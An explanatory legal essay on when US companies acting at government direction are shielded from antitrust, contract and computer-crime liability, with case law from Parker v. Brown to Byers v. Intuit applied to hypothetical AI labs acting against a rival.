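# Legal immunities for companies acting under government direction

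## Kinds of legal protection and kinds of government direction

Companies in the United States sometimes do things at a government's request that would ordinarily expose them to lawsuits or prosecution. A telephone company may hand over its customers' records, or a manufacturer may build a dangerous machine to military specifications. Congress has written some narrow rules and judges have developed others, each protecting certain companies against certain claims, but American law has no general rule that official instructions excuse such acts. People often call all of these narrow rules immunities, though few are in the strict sense.

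The same rules would apply to a newer situation, in which a government wants one developer of advanced AI (a "lab") to stop or slow another, and the lab complies. If the other lab then loses customers, computing power or months of work, these rules would determine who could sue the first lab and what they could win.

### Who could sue or prosecute

The rival is the obvious plaintiff, and it could recover the most under antitrust law, which forbids monopolization and agreements that restrain competition. The Clayton Act of 1914, in the section GovInfo publishes as *Suits by persons injured*, entitles anyone whose business or property is injured by an antitrust violation to three times the damages, plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. A rival that proved a loss of $200 million would collect $600 million plus costs and fees. If several labs acted together, each is liable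 for the whole trebled amount, and under the Supreme Court's decision in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), a lab that pays cannot make the others contribute. Outside antitrust law, the rival could claim compensation for its actual loss from a broken contract or a tort (a civil wrong such as interfering with someone's business).

Customers can sue too, if the conduct raised the prices they pay or cut off a service they had paid for. State attorneys general can seek treble damages on behalf of their residents and can enforce their own states' antitrust and consumer-protection laws. They do not work for the President, and a request from the federal government does not bind them.

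Federal prosecutors can seek the heaviest penalties. An illegal agreement between competitors is a felony under the Sherman Act of 1890, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual. In practice, the Justice Department brings criminal antitrust charges mostly for plain cartel conduct, such as price-fixing. Breaking into a computer is a separate federal crime.

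An administration that asked for the conduct is unlikely to prosecute it, but the next one might. Prosecutors generally have five years from the end of an offense to bring charges, a year longer than a presidential term. Federal agencies also buy a good deal of AI, so the government could be an injured customer. Under *Suits by United States; amount of recovery; prejudgment interest*, published by Counsel Stack, the United States may sue for treble damages when an antitrust violation harms its business or property.

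### What each kind of protection does

Six kinds of protection come up in these disputes, and companies and their lawyers do not always keep them apart.

- An immunity from suit is a right not to stand trial at all, whether or not the conduct was lawful. If the trial judge rejects the claim, the company can usually appeal at once, before any trial.
- A defense to liability is a reason for winning the case. The company has to establish it in the ordinary course of the lawsuit, which can mean years of handing over documents and giving testimony, and it normally has to wait for a final judgment before it can appeal. The Supreme Court relied on this difference in *GEO Group v. Menocal* (2026), which FindLaw reproduces.
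- An antitrust exemption takes some conduct outside the antitrust laws altogether. Congress has written several, and courts have inferred others. An exemption does nothing about a claim for breach of contract or a charge of computer crime.
- Preemption is the displacement of state law by conflicting federal law. It can defeat a tort claim or a state antitrust claim. It cannot defeat a claim under the Sherman Act, which is itself federal law.
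- An indemnity is a promise to pay someone else's losses. The lab still loses the case, and the government (if it keeps the promise) reimburses it. Federal officials generally cannot make an open-ended promise of this kind without a statute that allows it, and nobody can serve a prison sentence on an executive's behalf.
- A non-enforcement assurance is an official's promise not to prosecute or penalize conduct that a statute still forbids. The rival never made that promise and can sue regardless.

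The value of a legal protection therefore depends largely on which claims it covers. Suppose the rival sues under the Sherman Act and also under state law for interference with its contracts. Preemption might defeat the state claim but not the federal one, while an antitrust exemption might do roughly the reverse.

Protection can depend on the remedy as well as the claim. A shield against damages need not stop an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Damages make a company pay for past conduct, and many shields exist because lawmakers or judges thought it unfair to make a company pay for having obeyed the government. That reason has little bearing on future conduct. Once a court has found the conduct unlawful, an order to stop does not penalize the company for its earlier obedience. Similarly, qualified immunity protects public officials from many suits for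 money but not from injunctions.

Congress also put the two antitrust remedies in separate sections. *Injunctive relief for private parties; exception; costs*, in Justia's 2024 text, allows a company to obtain an injunction against threatened loss, even if it has not yet lost anything, on the principles that courts apply to injunctions generally. A statute that bars only liability for damages therefore still allows injunctions, unless its wording or purpose also covers them.

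In a fast-moving field, a rival lab may want an injunction more than damages, because getting its computing capacity back within a month could be worth more than treble damages after six years of litigation. The injunction would also defeat the government's purpose, and the lab that complied would then have an official asking for one thing and a judge ordering the opposite. The government could oppose the injunction. Judges weigh the public interest before granting one, and they tend to take a national security argument seriously when the government makes it in court.

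### Forms of direction, from statute to request

A lab's protection also depends on the form the government's direction takes. From most to least legal weight, the forms are a statute, a formal order, a contract term, a government-sponsored agreement, and an informal request. This ranking reflects what a judge could give effect to, and it is a poor guide to how much pressure a company feels.

A statute gives the strongest protection because Congress wrote the antitrust, computer-crime and patent laws and can exempt particular conduct from them. If Congress required one lab to cut off another, that requirement would be a defense to most federal claims and would override conflicting state law, subject to the Constitution.

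A formal order comes from an official using a power that Congress delegated, and it has legal force only within the limits of that power. On June 12, 2026, for example, the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce had used such private "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

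Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone. Commerce withdrew the controls at the end of the month, after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

The legal basis was doubtful throughout. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, yet restricted foreign nationals of every country. It also questions whether answering a user's prompt "exports" anything, since the user never receives the model and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. A lawsuit filed on June 23 raised the same objection.

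If Anthropic's customers had sued over the lost service, the company could have cited the letter in its defense against foreign customers, and the dispute would then have been over whether the letter was valid. The company would have had a harder time defending itself against American customers, because the letter did not require it to cut them off.

A contract term binds the lab that signed it and gives a court a written record of what the government wanted. But a lab and an agency cannot waive a third company's rights, and judges look closely at whether the contract called for the act, as they did in *Menocal*.

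Agreements that the government sponsors offer even weaker protection, with the large exception of those covered by the Defense Production Act (DPA). This 1950 law lets the President prioritize contracts, allocate resources and sponsor industry agreements for national defense, and it provides an antitrust defense for agreements that meet its requirements. Without a statute of that kind, antitrust law still applies to an agreement between competitors, even if the government sponsored it.

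In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan of internal controls and independent audits. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and "morally binding" was President Trump's own description, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. By December the companies had accepted deadlines, including December 31 for hiring an external auditor, but the pledges remained voluntary, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Under the published terms, each company is supposed to control its own models, but Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). If the signers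 took that literally and began to act against one another, or against a company that had not signed, the accord would give them no antitrust defense.

### Informal influence in 2026

Requests that nobody has to obey rank lowest. The US government used such requests to shape several AI model releases in 2026, without invoking the DPA.

The formal starting point was a June 2 White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them, and could work with the government to choose those partners. The order barred reading this part as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, and it ended with a standard clause that it creates no right or benefit enforceable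 in court. It would give very little support to a lab that cited it in its defense.

Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came out of conversations with two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the model would go first to a short list of partners and that the government would approve access "customer by customer". By mid-July, the headline of *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) attributed that decision to the government and no longer to the labs.

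The White House described its role differently. Axios reported in *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* that, after OpenAI announced a wide release, officials said they had neither approved nor disapproved it. If a customer who was denied access sued a company, the company would want to prove that the government made the choice, and the customer would cite the government's denial.

The process also left outsiders few documents to examine. The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Later in September, the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers until it was sure that US systems were secure, according to a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models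 From British Testers* (2026).

Companies had reasons to comply. Axios noted that the export controls on Anthropic were fresh in everyone's mind, and in February the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk after giving it an ultimatum. A request could therefore put considerable pressure on a company even though it had almost no legal force. This suits the government, which need not show that any statute allows what it wants. It puts the company at a disadvantage, because the word "voluntary" makes it hard to argue later that it had no choice.

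All of these requests concerned what a lab did with its own models, but a company left off the list for early access could still lose ground to competitors that were on it.

### Four test cases

The four cases below are invented. In each, Lab A and Lab B are competing American companies. Lab B is breaking no law, and Lab A acts because federal officials want it to, though it may also gain from Lab B's trouble. The officials could convey what they want in any of the five forms, from a statute down to a telephone call.

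1. Lab A cuts off Lab B's computing or model access. Lab B rents data-center capacity from Lab A, or builds its products on Lab A's models, and Lab A ends the service. A company acting alone may usually choose its customers, so Lab B needs something more, such as a contract that Lab A broke or proof that Lab A was protecting a monopoly. It would probably ask first for an injunction to restore the service.

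2. Lab A and several other labs agree to halt a certain kind of work and to deny services to Lab B, which refuses to join. Officials may have brought the labs together and even drafted the terms. Lab B would call this a group boycott, and the Sherman Act's rules on agreements between competitors apply directly. Treble damages are in play for every participant, and a criminal charge is at least conceivable.

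3. Lab A disables Lab B's training run, the long computation that produces a new model, by entering Lab B's systems without permission. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorized access of this kind a crime and also lets the victim sue. Section 4 of the June 2 executive order told the Attorney General to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally, and it made no exception for companies that believe they are helping the government.

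4. Lab A copies Lab B's patented or secret technology for government use. An agency wants a system that depends on Lab B's method, and Lab A builds it without a license. Lab B could sue for patent infringement if it holds a patent, or for misappropriation if it had kept the method as a trade secret, and the theft of a trade secret can also be a federal crime.

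## Antitrust immunity for conduct directed by a US state

A company can sometimes restrain competition without violating federal antitrust law because a US state wanted the restraint. Lawyers call this protection state-action immunity, where "state" means a US state such as California, not the federal government. A long line of Supreme Court cases shows how much government involvement judges expect before they excuse a private company. When the immunity applies, the Sherman Act does not cover the conduct, so a plaintiff can obtain neither an injunction nor treble damages under it.

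### The raisin case

The doctrine comes from a dispute over raisins. According to *American Constitutionalism* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013), raisin prices soared during the First World War and crashed afterwards, even as growers devoted more land to raisin grapes. California tried to prop up farm prices with its Agricultural Prorate Act of 1933.

In *Parker v. Brown*, Chief Justice Stone (1943) described how the program worked for the 1940 crop. Growers had to deliver all the raisins they wanted to market to receiving stations. At least 20 percent went into a "surplus pool" for by-products and similar uses, and 50 percent went into a "stabilization pool", which a committee sold in a way meant to steady the market. Growers could sell only the remaining 30 percent through ordinary channels, and selling more was a crime. The price they received rose from $45 a ton to $55 or higher.

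Porter Brown, a raisin grower and packer who had already contracted to sell 762.5 tons of that crop, sued the state officials in charge and won an injunction. Brown had based the case on the Constitution's Commerce Clause, but the U.S. Supreme Court raised the Sherman Act itself and ordered a second argument on it, as Justice John Paul Stevens later recounted in *Cantor v. Detroit Edison Co.* (1976).

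Stone assumed that the program would have been illegal if private growers had organized it, and that Congress could have forbidden states to run such programs. But the Sherman Act does not mention states, and its sponsor had described it as a measure against business combinations. Stone reasoned that because the states are also sovereign, judges should not lightly infer that Congress meant to take away a state's control over its own officers when it had not said so. The Court ruled unanimously against Brown in *Parker v. Brown*.

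Stone added a limit that later cases often quote, which is that a state cannot immunize violators of the Sherman Act simply by authorizing the violation or declaring it lawful. The raisin program came close to this limit because growers had a large part in it. Ten of them could petition for a plan, a committee drawn mostly from their nominees drafted it, and it took effect only if 65 percent of the growers, owning 51 percent of the acreage, consented. In Stone's view, the program was still immune because a state commission held public hearings, could modify the plan and had to approve it, and the state then enforced it with criminal penalties. He treated the growers' vote as a condition that the legislature had attached to its own regulation.

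### The two-part test

The test courts now apply comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *California Retail Liquor Dealers Assn. v. Midcal Aluminum, Inc.* (1980), or *Midcal*. California required wine producers and wholesalers to file resale prices with the state, and nobody could sell to a retailer at any other price. The state charged Midcal Aluminum, a distributor in southern California, with selling 27 cases of Gallo wine below the filed price. Facing a fine or the suspension of its license, Midcal admitted the charge and asked a court to stop the pricing scheme.

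Under *Midcal*, a restraint is immune only if the state has clearly articulated it as state policy and the state itself actively supervises it. The wine program met the first requirement because the legislature plainly intended to let producers control resale prices. It failed the second because state officials enforced the prices producers chose but did not set the prices, review whether they were reasonable or monitor the market. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for all eight participating justices, called this a "gauzy cloak of state involvement" over private price-fixing. He noted that a state would be immune if it took complete control of liquor distribution.

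*Parker* and *Midcal* were both disputes with state officials, which left some doubt about whether private defendants could claim the same immunity. In *Southern Motor Carriers Rate Conference, Inc. v. United States* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that they could. Justice Powell wrote that if only officials had the immunity, an opponent could defeat any state program by suing the companies that took part in it.

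### Clear articulation

The clear articulation requirement concerns what the state intended, which a regulator's approval does not necessarily establish. In *Cantor*, decided four years before *Midcal*, a druggist who sold light bulbs sued Detroit Edison, the only electricity supplier for about five million people in southeastern Michigan. Since 1886 the company or its predecessor had given customers bulbs at no extra charge, and in 1972 it gave out about 18.6 million. The company replied that the Michigan Public Service Commission had approved the practice as part of its rates, and that it could not lawfully stop until the commission approved new rates.

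Detroit Edison lost 6–3. Michigan regulated electricity closely, but neither its legislature nor the commission had ever examined whether giving away light bulbs was a good idea or how it affected other sellers. Stevens concluded that the state was neutral on the matter and that the choice had been mainly the company's.

Stevens was willing to assume that holding a company liable merely for obeying a state command would be unacceptable. He doubted that this assumption would decide any actual case, because private and public decisions are usually mixed. An AI lab that suggested to officials that a rival be excluded, and was then ordered to exclude it, would have trouble claiming that it had only obeyed.

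Stevens also wrote, in a part of the opinion that only three other justices joined, that a claim to this immunity resembles an ordinary defense to liability. Federal appeals courts have since disagreed about whether a defendant who is denied the immunity may appeal before trial, so it is unsettled whether state-action immunity is strictly an immunity from suit.

A company does not have to show that the state compelled its conduct. In *Southern Motor Carriers*, trucking companies in four southeastern states belonged to "rate bureaus", private associations that proposed shared rates to state regulators. The states allowed this but did not require it, and any trucker could file a separate proposal. The federal government sued, and the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States* (1984) argued that private conduct counts as state action only if the state compels it.

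The truckers won, 7–2. Powell reasoned that a state may have good grounds for permitting conduct without requiring it. Joint proposals saved regulators work, while the freedom to file separately kept some pressure on prices. A rule that protected only compelled conduct would push states toward compulsion, and competition would suffer more. Powell still regarded compulsion as often the best evidence of what a state wants. (European competition law is stricter, and generally excuses only conduct that a government required.)

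Three of the four states had statutes that expressly allowed joint proposals. Mississippi's legislature had not addressed them, but the majority found it sufficient that the legislature had told a commission to prescribe "just and reasonable" rates, and so had clearly replaced the market with regulation. The policy must still come from the state acting as sovereign, for example through its legislature or supreme court, and not from an agency alone.

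Some lower courts then read this part of the test generously, until a hospital merger in Albany, Georgia, reached the Supreme Court. A 1941 Georgia law allowed counties and cities to create public hospital authorities with 27 powers, including the power to acquire hospitals, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides FTC v. Phoebe Putney Health System, Inc* (2013). The Albany authority already owned one hospital and arranged to buy a second.

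The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, sued to block the purchase, and the State of Georgia joined the suit. According to Justia's *Fed. Trade Comm'n v. Phoebe Putney Health Sys., Inc* (2013), two lower courts found the deal immune because they considered reduced competition a foreseeable result of the 1941 law. SCOTUSblog's *Federal Trade Commission v. Phoebe Putney Health System, Inc* lists the vote to reverse as 9–0.

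According to an article on Mondaq, the appeals court had asked only whether the legislature could have "reasonably anticipated" the harm to competition, and the justices found that test too loose. The loss of competition has to be the inherent, logical or ordinary result of the power the legislature granted. Setting everyone's trucking rates has that result, but most hospital purchases leave plenty of competitors, so a general power to buy hospitals doesn't meet the test.

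On this reasoning, a state law that told an agency to "promote the safe development of AI" would probably not protect labs that cut off a rival, because an agency can promote safety in many ways without excluding anyone. A law that required providers to refuse service to developers who failed a certain test would be much closer to Mississippi's trucking law.

### Active supervision

Title insurance protects a property buyer against hidden defects in the seller's ownership. In the 1970s and early 1980s, insurers in several states set common fees for the searches and examinations behind these policies. They filed the fees with state insurance offices, and a fee took effect unless officials rejected it within a set period, such as 30 days. When the FTC brought a price-fixing case, it conceded that the four states still involved had clearly articulated their policies, so the dispute was over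 the states' supervision of the fees.

In *FTC v. Ticor Title Ins. Co* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 6–3 to deny immunity to insurers in Wisconsin and Montana, where state officials had ample power to supervise fees but had barely used it. At most, the officials checked the arithmetic. Wisconsin's commissioner asked for the justification for a 1971 increase but didn't receive it until 1978, and the higher fees remained in force throughout. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that an unused power to supervise is no substitute for a decision by the state. Officials must have exercised enough independent judgment that the details of the restraint came from the state and not simply from an agreement among companies.

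Kennedy allowed for regulators who review samples and for occasional lapses, and he tied the ruling to the seriousness of price-fixing. But a scheme that treats official silence as approval is still dangerous for the companies that rely on it.

The supervisor must also be independent of the industry, as a dispute in North Carolina showed. Six of the eight members of the state's Board of Dental Examiners had to be practicing dentists elected by other dentists. Around 2003, non-dentists began whitening teeth at lower prices, and dentists complained to the board, mostly about the prices. One of the board's officers spoke of "going forth to do battle". Starting in 2006, the board sent at least 47 letters on official letterhead telling the newcomers or their suppliers to stop, many of which warned that unlicensed dentistry was a crime. It also advised shopping malls to consider evicting whitening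 kiosks, and the newcomers left the market.

The board was a state agency by statute, and argued that it therefore needed no supervision. The Court disagreed, 6–3, in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), which FindLaw reproduces. Kennedy, again writing for the majority, held that an agency controlled by active participants in the market it regulates needs supervision just as a trade association does. The risk is that members will confuse their own interests with the state's, even in good faith. (Cities are different: they need a clear state policy but no state supervision, because voters can hold them to account and they have no private price-fixing agenda.)

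North Carolina's law did not mention teeth whitening, and no official outside the board had decided to act against the newcomers. The board sent warning letters, although it could have gone to court or proposed a formal rule, either of which would have involved someone independent.

Kennedy described the inquiry into supervision as flexible, with a few fixed requirements. The supervisor must review the substance of the decision as well as the procedure behind it, and have the power to veto or modify it. The supervisor must also actually make a decision, and cannot be an active market participant. A state AI board made up mostly of employees on leave from the leading labs would raise the same problem as the dental board, whatever the statute called it.

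### Federalism and the cartel objection

The case for the doctrine rests on federalism, the division of power between the states and the national government. States license professions, set utility rates and limit who may enter certain trades, and such rules often restrain competition. If the Sherman Act applied to all of them, federal judges could strike down state laws for being anticompetitive, and little suggests that Congress wanted this when it passed the Act in 1890. By 1985 Congress had left *Parker* unchanged for more than 40 years, and Powell's majority in *Southern Motor Carriers* took this as a reason to keep it.

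Critics object that the doctrine lets states license cartels. Powell himself called the raisin program a cartel of private producers. Between 90 and 95 percent of California's raisins left the state, so most of the people who paid the higher price had no vote in California. Stevens, dissenting in *Southern Motor Carriers*, argued that only Congress may authorize price-fixing. He would have protected private companies only when a state compelled them to do what federal law forbids, because only then do they face contradictory commands.

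The majority answered that the two-part test makes a state take public responsibility for the restraints on competition it wants. Many states seem to accept this. In *Ticor*, Wisconsin and Montana, whose own programs were at issue, joined 34 other states in asking the U.S. Supreme Court to keep the immunity narrow. They did not want judges to treat ordinary regulation as permission for price-fixing.

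This is good evidence that strict supervision does not seriously hamper state governments. Strict supervision does much less to protect consumers in other states, because neither part of the test depends on whom the restraint harms. If California openly adopted a restraint on AI developers and supervised it diligently, the immunity would hold even if most of the customers and excluded companies were outside California. Congress could override the state, but a court applying *Midcal* could not refuse immunity for that reason.

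Companies, by contrast, complain that the protection is unreliable. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting in *Ticor*, pointed out that two companies could do the same thing in two states with identical laws, and one could owe treble damages because its regulator was lax. She wrote that a company with a choice would be "foolhardy" to follow such a policy, and that a company without a choice would be worse off. Justice Antonin Scalia voted with the majority but agreed that some companies would refuse to take part in such state programs. He accepted that result partly because he doubted whether *Parker* should protect private collusion at all.

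O'Connor's point applies strongly to an AI lab, which could read a statute before cutting off a competitor but could not know how carefully an official would later examine the file. In *Cantor*, Stevens and three other justices accepted that treble damages might be a legitimate concern if a company had justifiably believed its conduct was immune. They did not need to act on that concern, and the Clayton Act makes trebling mandatory, so a lab should not count on avoiding treble damages this way.

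### A California safety test for AI developers

Suppose the California legislature passes a law requiring companies that sell computing capacity or access to AI models to deny service to any developer that fails a safety test. Lab B fails the test, so Lab A, which rents data-center capacity to Lab B, ends the service. Lab B then sues Lab A under the Sherman Act.

In one version of the law, Lab A sends each proposed refusal to a state official with no ties to the industry. The official reads the test results and Lab B's response, and then approves or reverses the refusal in writing. Lab A should be immune because the legislature clearly ordered the exclusion of developers that fail, and a disinterested official with the power to reverse the refusal has reviewed its substance.

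Lab A might not need the immunity if the state made every choice itself. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Fisher v. Berkeley* (1986), a rent control case, that a restraint that a government imposes unilaterally does not become an agreement among companies just because they all have to obey it. If California wrote the test, ran it and named the developers to cut off, Lab B would have trouble finding an agreement to challenge. The immunity would still matter if Lab B accused Lab A of monopolization, which requires no agreement.

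In the other version, the labs write the test, run it and decide among themselves who has failed, and the state fines any lab that serves a developer that failed. This resembles California's wine program, except that the companies decide whom to refuse service rather than what prices to set. The state's policy is still clear, but no official has reviewed the decision to exclude Lab B, and the companies that made it stood to gain from it. Lab B could sue them for a group boycott, and they would not be immune despite the threat of fines, because wine wholesalers faced fines too and the wine program was not immune.

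A small cloud provider that had no part in the test and only obeyed the list would have a more sympathetic case. It could invoke Stevens's assumption about companies that only obey, although the Court has not developed that possibility.

Most real laws would fall between these two. If a refusal took effect automatically unless the official objected within 30 days, Lab A would want proof that someone had studied the file. If the official checked only that the labs had filled in the forms correctly, the review would not cover the substance of the refusal. If a state agency announced the policy without a statute behind it, Lab A would probably fail the clear articulation test, regardless of supervision.

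Even in the first version, the immunity covers only federal antitrust claims. California's legislature can change the state's own contract and antitrust law, so its statute may well give Lab A a separate defense to claims under those laws. The statute cannot excuse breaking into Lab B's systems or copying Lab B's patented method, because federal law forbids both.

The state law must also be valid. The raisin program had to survive separate challenges under the Commerce Clause and a federal farm statute. A state AI law that conflicted with an act of Congress would be invalid.

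### Requests from the President or the Pentagon

State-action immunity does not protect a lab that acts against a rival at the request of the President or the Pentagon. *Parker* protects state policy because the states are sovereign and Congress had shown no intent to override them. The President and the Pentagon belong to the same national government that enacted the Sherman Act, and neither can waive it. When a federal official asks a company to disregard the Act, there is no conflict between state and federal authority for a court to avoid.

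For federal programs, judges therefore ask whether Congress meant to exempt the conduct from antitrust law. In *Southern Motor Carriers*, Powell gave a practical reason for treating state and federal programs differently. If judges wrongly deny an exemption to a federal program, Congress can correct them with a new statute, but a state legislature cannot change federal antitrust law. Judges grant these implied federal exemptions sparingly and under separate rules.

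A lab could argue by analogy that the federal government deserves at least as much deference as California. That argument would be weak if the government had only made an informal request, which would probably fail both parts of the *Midcal* test. Typically no legislature has adopted the exclusion of the rival as policy, and an official who telephones to ask for a cutoff has not reviewed how the lab carries it out. Support from California's governor would not be enough unless the state's legislature adopted the restraint as policy and state officials supervised it.

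## Antitrust liability when the federal government asks for the conduct

Federal officials cannot excuse a company from the Sherman Act unless Congress has given them that power, even if they knew about the conduct, approved of it or asked for it. Federal involvement can still protect a company if Congress wrote an exemption, if antitrust law would conflict with a federal regulatory system, or, according to two appeals courts, if an agreement with a federal agency required the conduct.

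An excluded rival would have to bring its antitrust suit against the company because it cannot bring one against the agency. In *United States Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the Postal Service, as part of the federal government, is not subject to the antitrust laws.

### The gasoline buying programs of 1935

Gasoline prices collapsed in the early 1930s as crude oil poured out of a huge new field in East Texas. Small refiners had little storage, so they sold their surplus gasoline quickly at whatever price they could get, which lowered prices across the market.

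The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let industries adopt codes of conduct and exempted companies' actions under an approved code from antitrust law. Interior Secretary Harold Ickes administered the oil industry's code. In 1934 he asked Charles Arnott, a vice president of the oil company Socony-Vacuum, to organize efforts to end the industry's price wars.

Early in 1935 the major oil companies in the Midwest began buying the surplus gasoline themselves. Each took one or more small refiners as "dancing partners" and bought the gasoline they would otherwise have sold cheaply on the open market. Open-market prices rose, and so did prices in the many longer contracts that followed them. That May the Supreme Court struck down the Recovery Act's codes, which ended the antitrust exemption, but the companies kept buying into 1936.

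The Justice Department prosecuted, and a jury in Wisconsin found many of the companies and executives guilty. The defendants had offered evidence that federal officials knew about the buying program and went along with it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions before it, 5–2. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that even if officials had "winked at" the program or tacitly approved it, the companies would have gained no immunity. Congress had required formal approval under the Recovery Act for an exemption, and the companies had not obtained it for this program. Even formal approval would have lapsed with the Act. Douglas reasoned that if informal approval were enough, people whom Congress had never authorized would be setting national policy on competition.

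Franklin Roosevelt's administration prosecuted the companies even though they could point to a request from his Interior Secretary, Ickes, and few companies could show more encouragement than that. Roosevelt and Ickes both held office throughout. A lab that acts on an official's request therefore cannot assume it is safe from prosecution, even while that official is still in office.

Douglas's reasoning also applies under current law, so labs that relied on officials' encouragement instead of using the DPA's procedure for obtaining an antitrust defense would be in much the same position as the oil companies.

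### A restriction in a federal contract

A signed federal contract is stronger evidence than a conversation, but it does not confer immunity either. Otter Tail Power Company sold electricity in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some of the towns tried to set up municipal systems, Otter Tail refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry power to them from other suppliers, including the federal Bureau of Reclamation, which sold power from government dams. Otter Tail defended itself by citing its contract with the Bureau, which excused it from carrying power to towns where it was already the retailer.

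The defense failed in *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973). Douglas, again writing for the majority, agreed with the government's lawyers that contracting officers "do not have the power to grant immunity from the Sherman Act." The Bureau had accepted the restriction only because Otter Tail insisted on it. Douglas left some room for other contracts, writing that their validity depends on the agency's governing statutes.

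### Exemptions that Congress wrote

An express exemption is the safest protection, but courts read these exemptions narrowly, and the existing ones do not cover an attack on a rival. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Nicholas Felstead of the Center for Law & AI Risk discusses two that come close to covering AI safety work. One of them, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, gives qualifying joint research a more lenient legal test and can limit a plaintiff to its actual losses rather than triple damages. But the Act excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would not help labs that agreed to stop developing something.

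The other is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies that exchange information about cyber threats. Felstead sees some merit in applying it to safety research that labs share, but thinks the uncertainty justifies a new exemption. Neither law gives a company reason to think it may cut off a competitor.

### Conflict with a regulatory system

Congress sometimes regulates an industry so closely that applying antitrust law would interfere with the regulation. If the regulatory statute does not mention antitrust, courts may still hold that it displaced antitrust law for the conduct in question, which lawyers call implied repeal.

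An early dispute resembles the second test case, in which several labs deny services to a rival. In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange ordered its member firms to remove the private telephone lines connecting them to Harold Silver's securities businesses in Dallas, and it refused to explain why. Although federal law required the exchange to regulate its members, the Supreme Court denied it antitrust immunity in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963). The Court did so largely because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could not review how the exchange applied its rules in a particular case, so without antitrust law nobody would have checked whether the exchange had a good reason.

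The banks in *Credit Suisse Securities v. Billing* (2007) did better. Sixty investors accused ten leading investment banks of conspiring to inflate their earnings when technology companies first sold shares to the public. According to the investors, the banks would sell shares in a popular offering only to customers who promised to buy more later at higher prices, pay unusually high commissions or buy less attractive securities. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, asked whether the antitrust claims were clearly incompatible with securities law. The Court considered four factors:

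1. whether the regulator had legal authority to supervise the conduct
2. whether the regulator had actually used that authority
3. whether applying both sets of laws would risk conflicting guidance, duties or standards of conduct
4. whether the conduct lay squarely within the area that securities law regulates

All four factors favored the banks, even though the SEC disapproved of much of what the investors described. Banks must talk to customers about how many shares they want and at what price, and the line between permitted and forbidden conversations is fine. Breyer worried that different judges and juries would draw that line in different places, and that banks would then avoid conversations the SEC wanted them to have. The investors also had less need for antitrust law, because the SEC must consider competition when it makes rules and investors can sue under the securities laws.

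An AI lab would have difficulty with the first two factors. No federal agency supervises sales of computing power between developers in a way comparable to the SEC's supervision of share offerings, and the June 2 executive order disclaimed mandatory licensing for new models. Occasional phone calls from the White House do not amount to a regulatory system. If Congress created an AI regulator with detailed powers over access to computing, a lab's argument would be much stronger, unless the statute also preserved antitrust law, as the Telecommunications Act of 1996 expressly does.

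### Agreements that require the conduct

Two appeals courts have protected companies from antitrust liability because an agreement with a federal agency required the conduct. These rulings are the closest that antitrust law comes to a general defense for companies acting under federal direction.

In the 1990s Network Solutions maintained the master file of the internet's top-level domains, such as .com, under an agreement with the National Science Foundation. A company called Name.Space wanted Network Solutions to add hundreds of new top-level domains. Network Solutions consulted the Foundation, which told it to add none while the government worked out a policy. In 1998 an amendment to the agreement required Network Solutions to get written direction from the government before changing the file.

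In *Name.Space v. Network Solutions* (2000), the federal appeals court in New York held that Network Solutions was immune from antitrust liability for refusing to add domains, because the explicit terms of its agreement with the government and the government's policy for managing domain names compelled the refusal. The court declined to grant immunity merely because the company was a government contractor, so its reasoning would not have covered other conduct that harmed Name.Space.

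*Byers v. Intuit* (2010) extended this protection to an arrangement among competitors. In 2002 an alliance of tax-software companies agreed to offer free online tax filing to at least 60 percent of taxpayers, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed not to offer its own free service. Some companies then began offering free filing to everyone. A new agreement in 2005 limited the free program to the 70 percent of taxpayers with the lowest incomes. Stacie Byers, a customer who had paid to file, argued that the companies had fixed prices by agreeing to this limit.

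The federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against Byers. The companies had acted under an agreement with the IRS that set the disputed limit, and Congress had told the IRS in a 1998 law to work with private companies to increase electronic filing.

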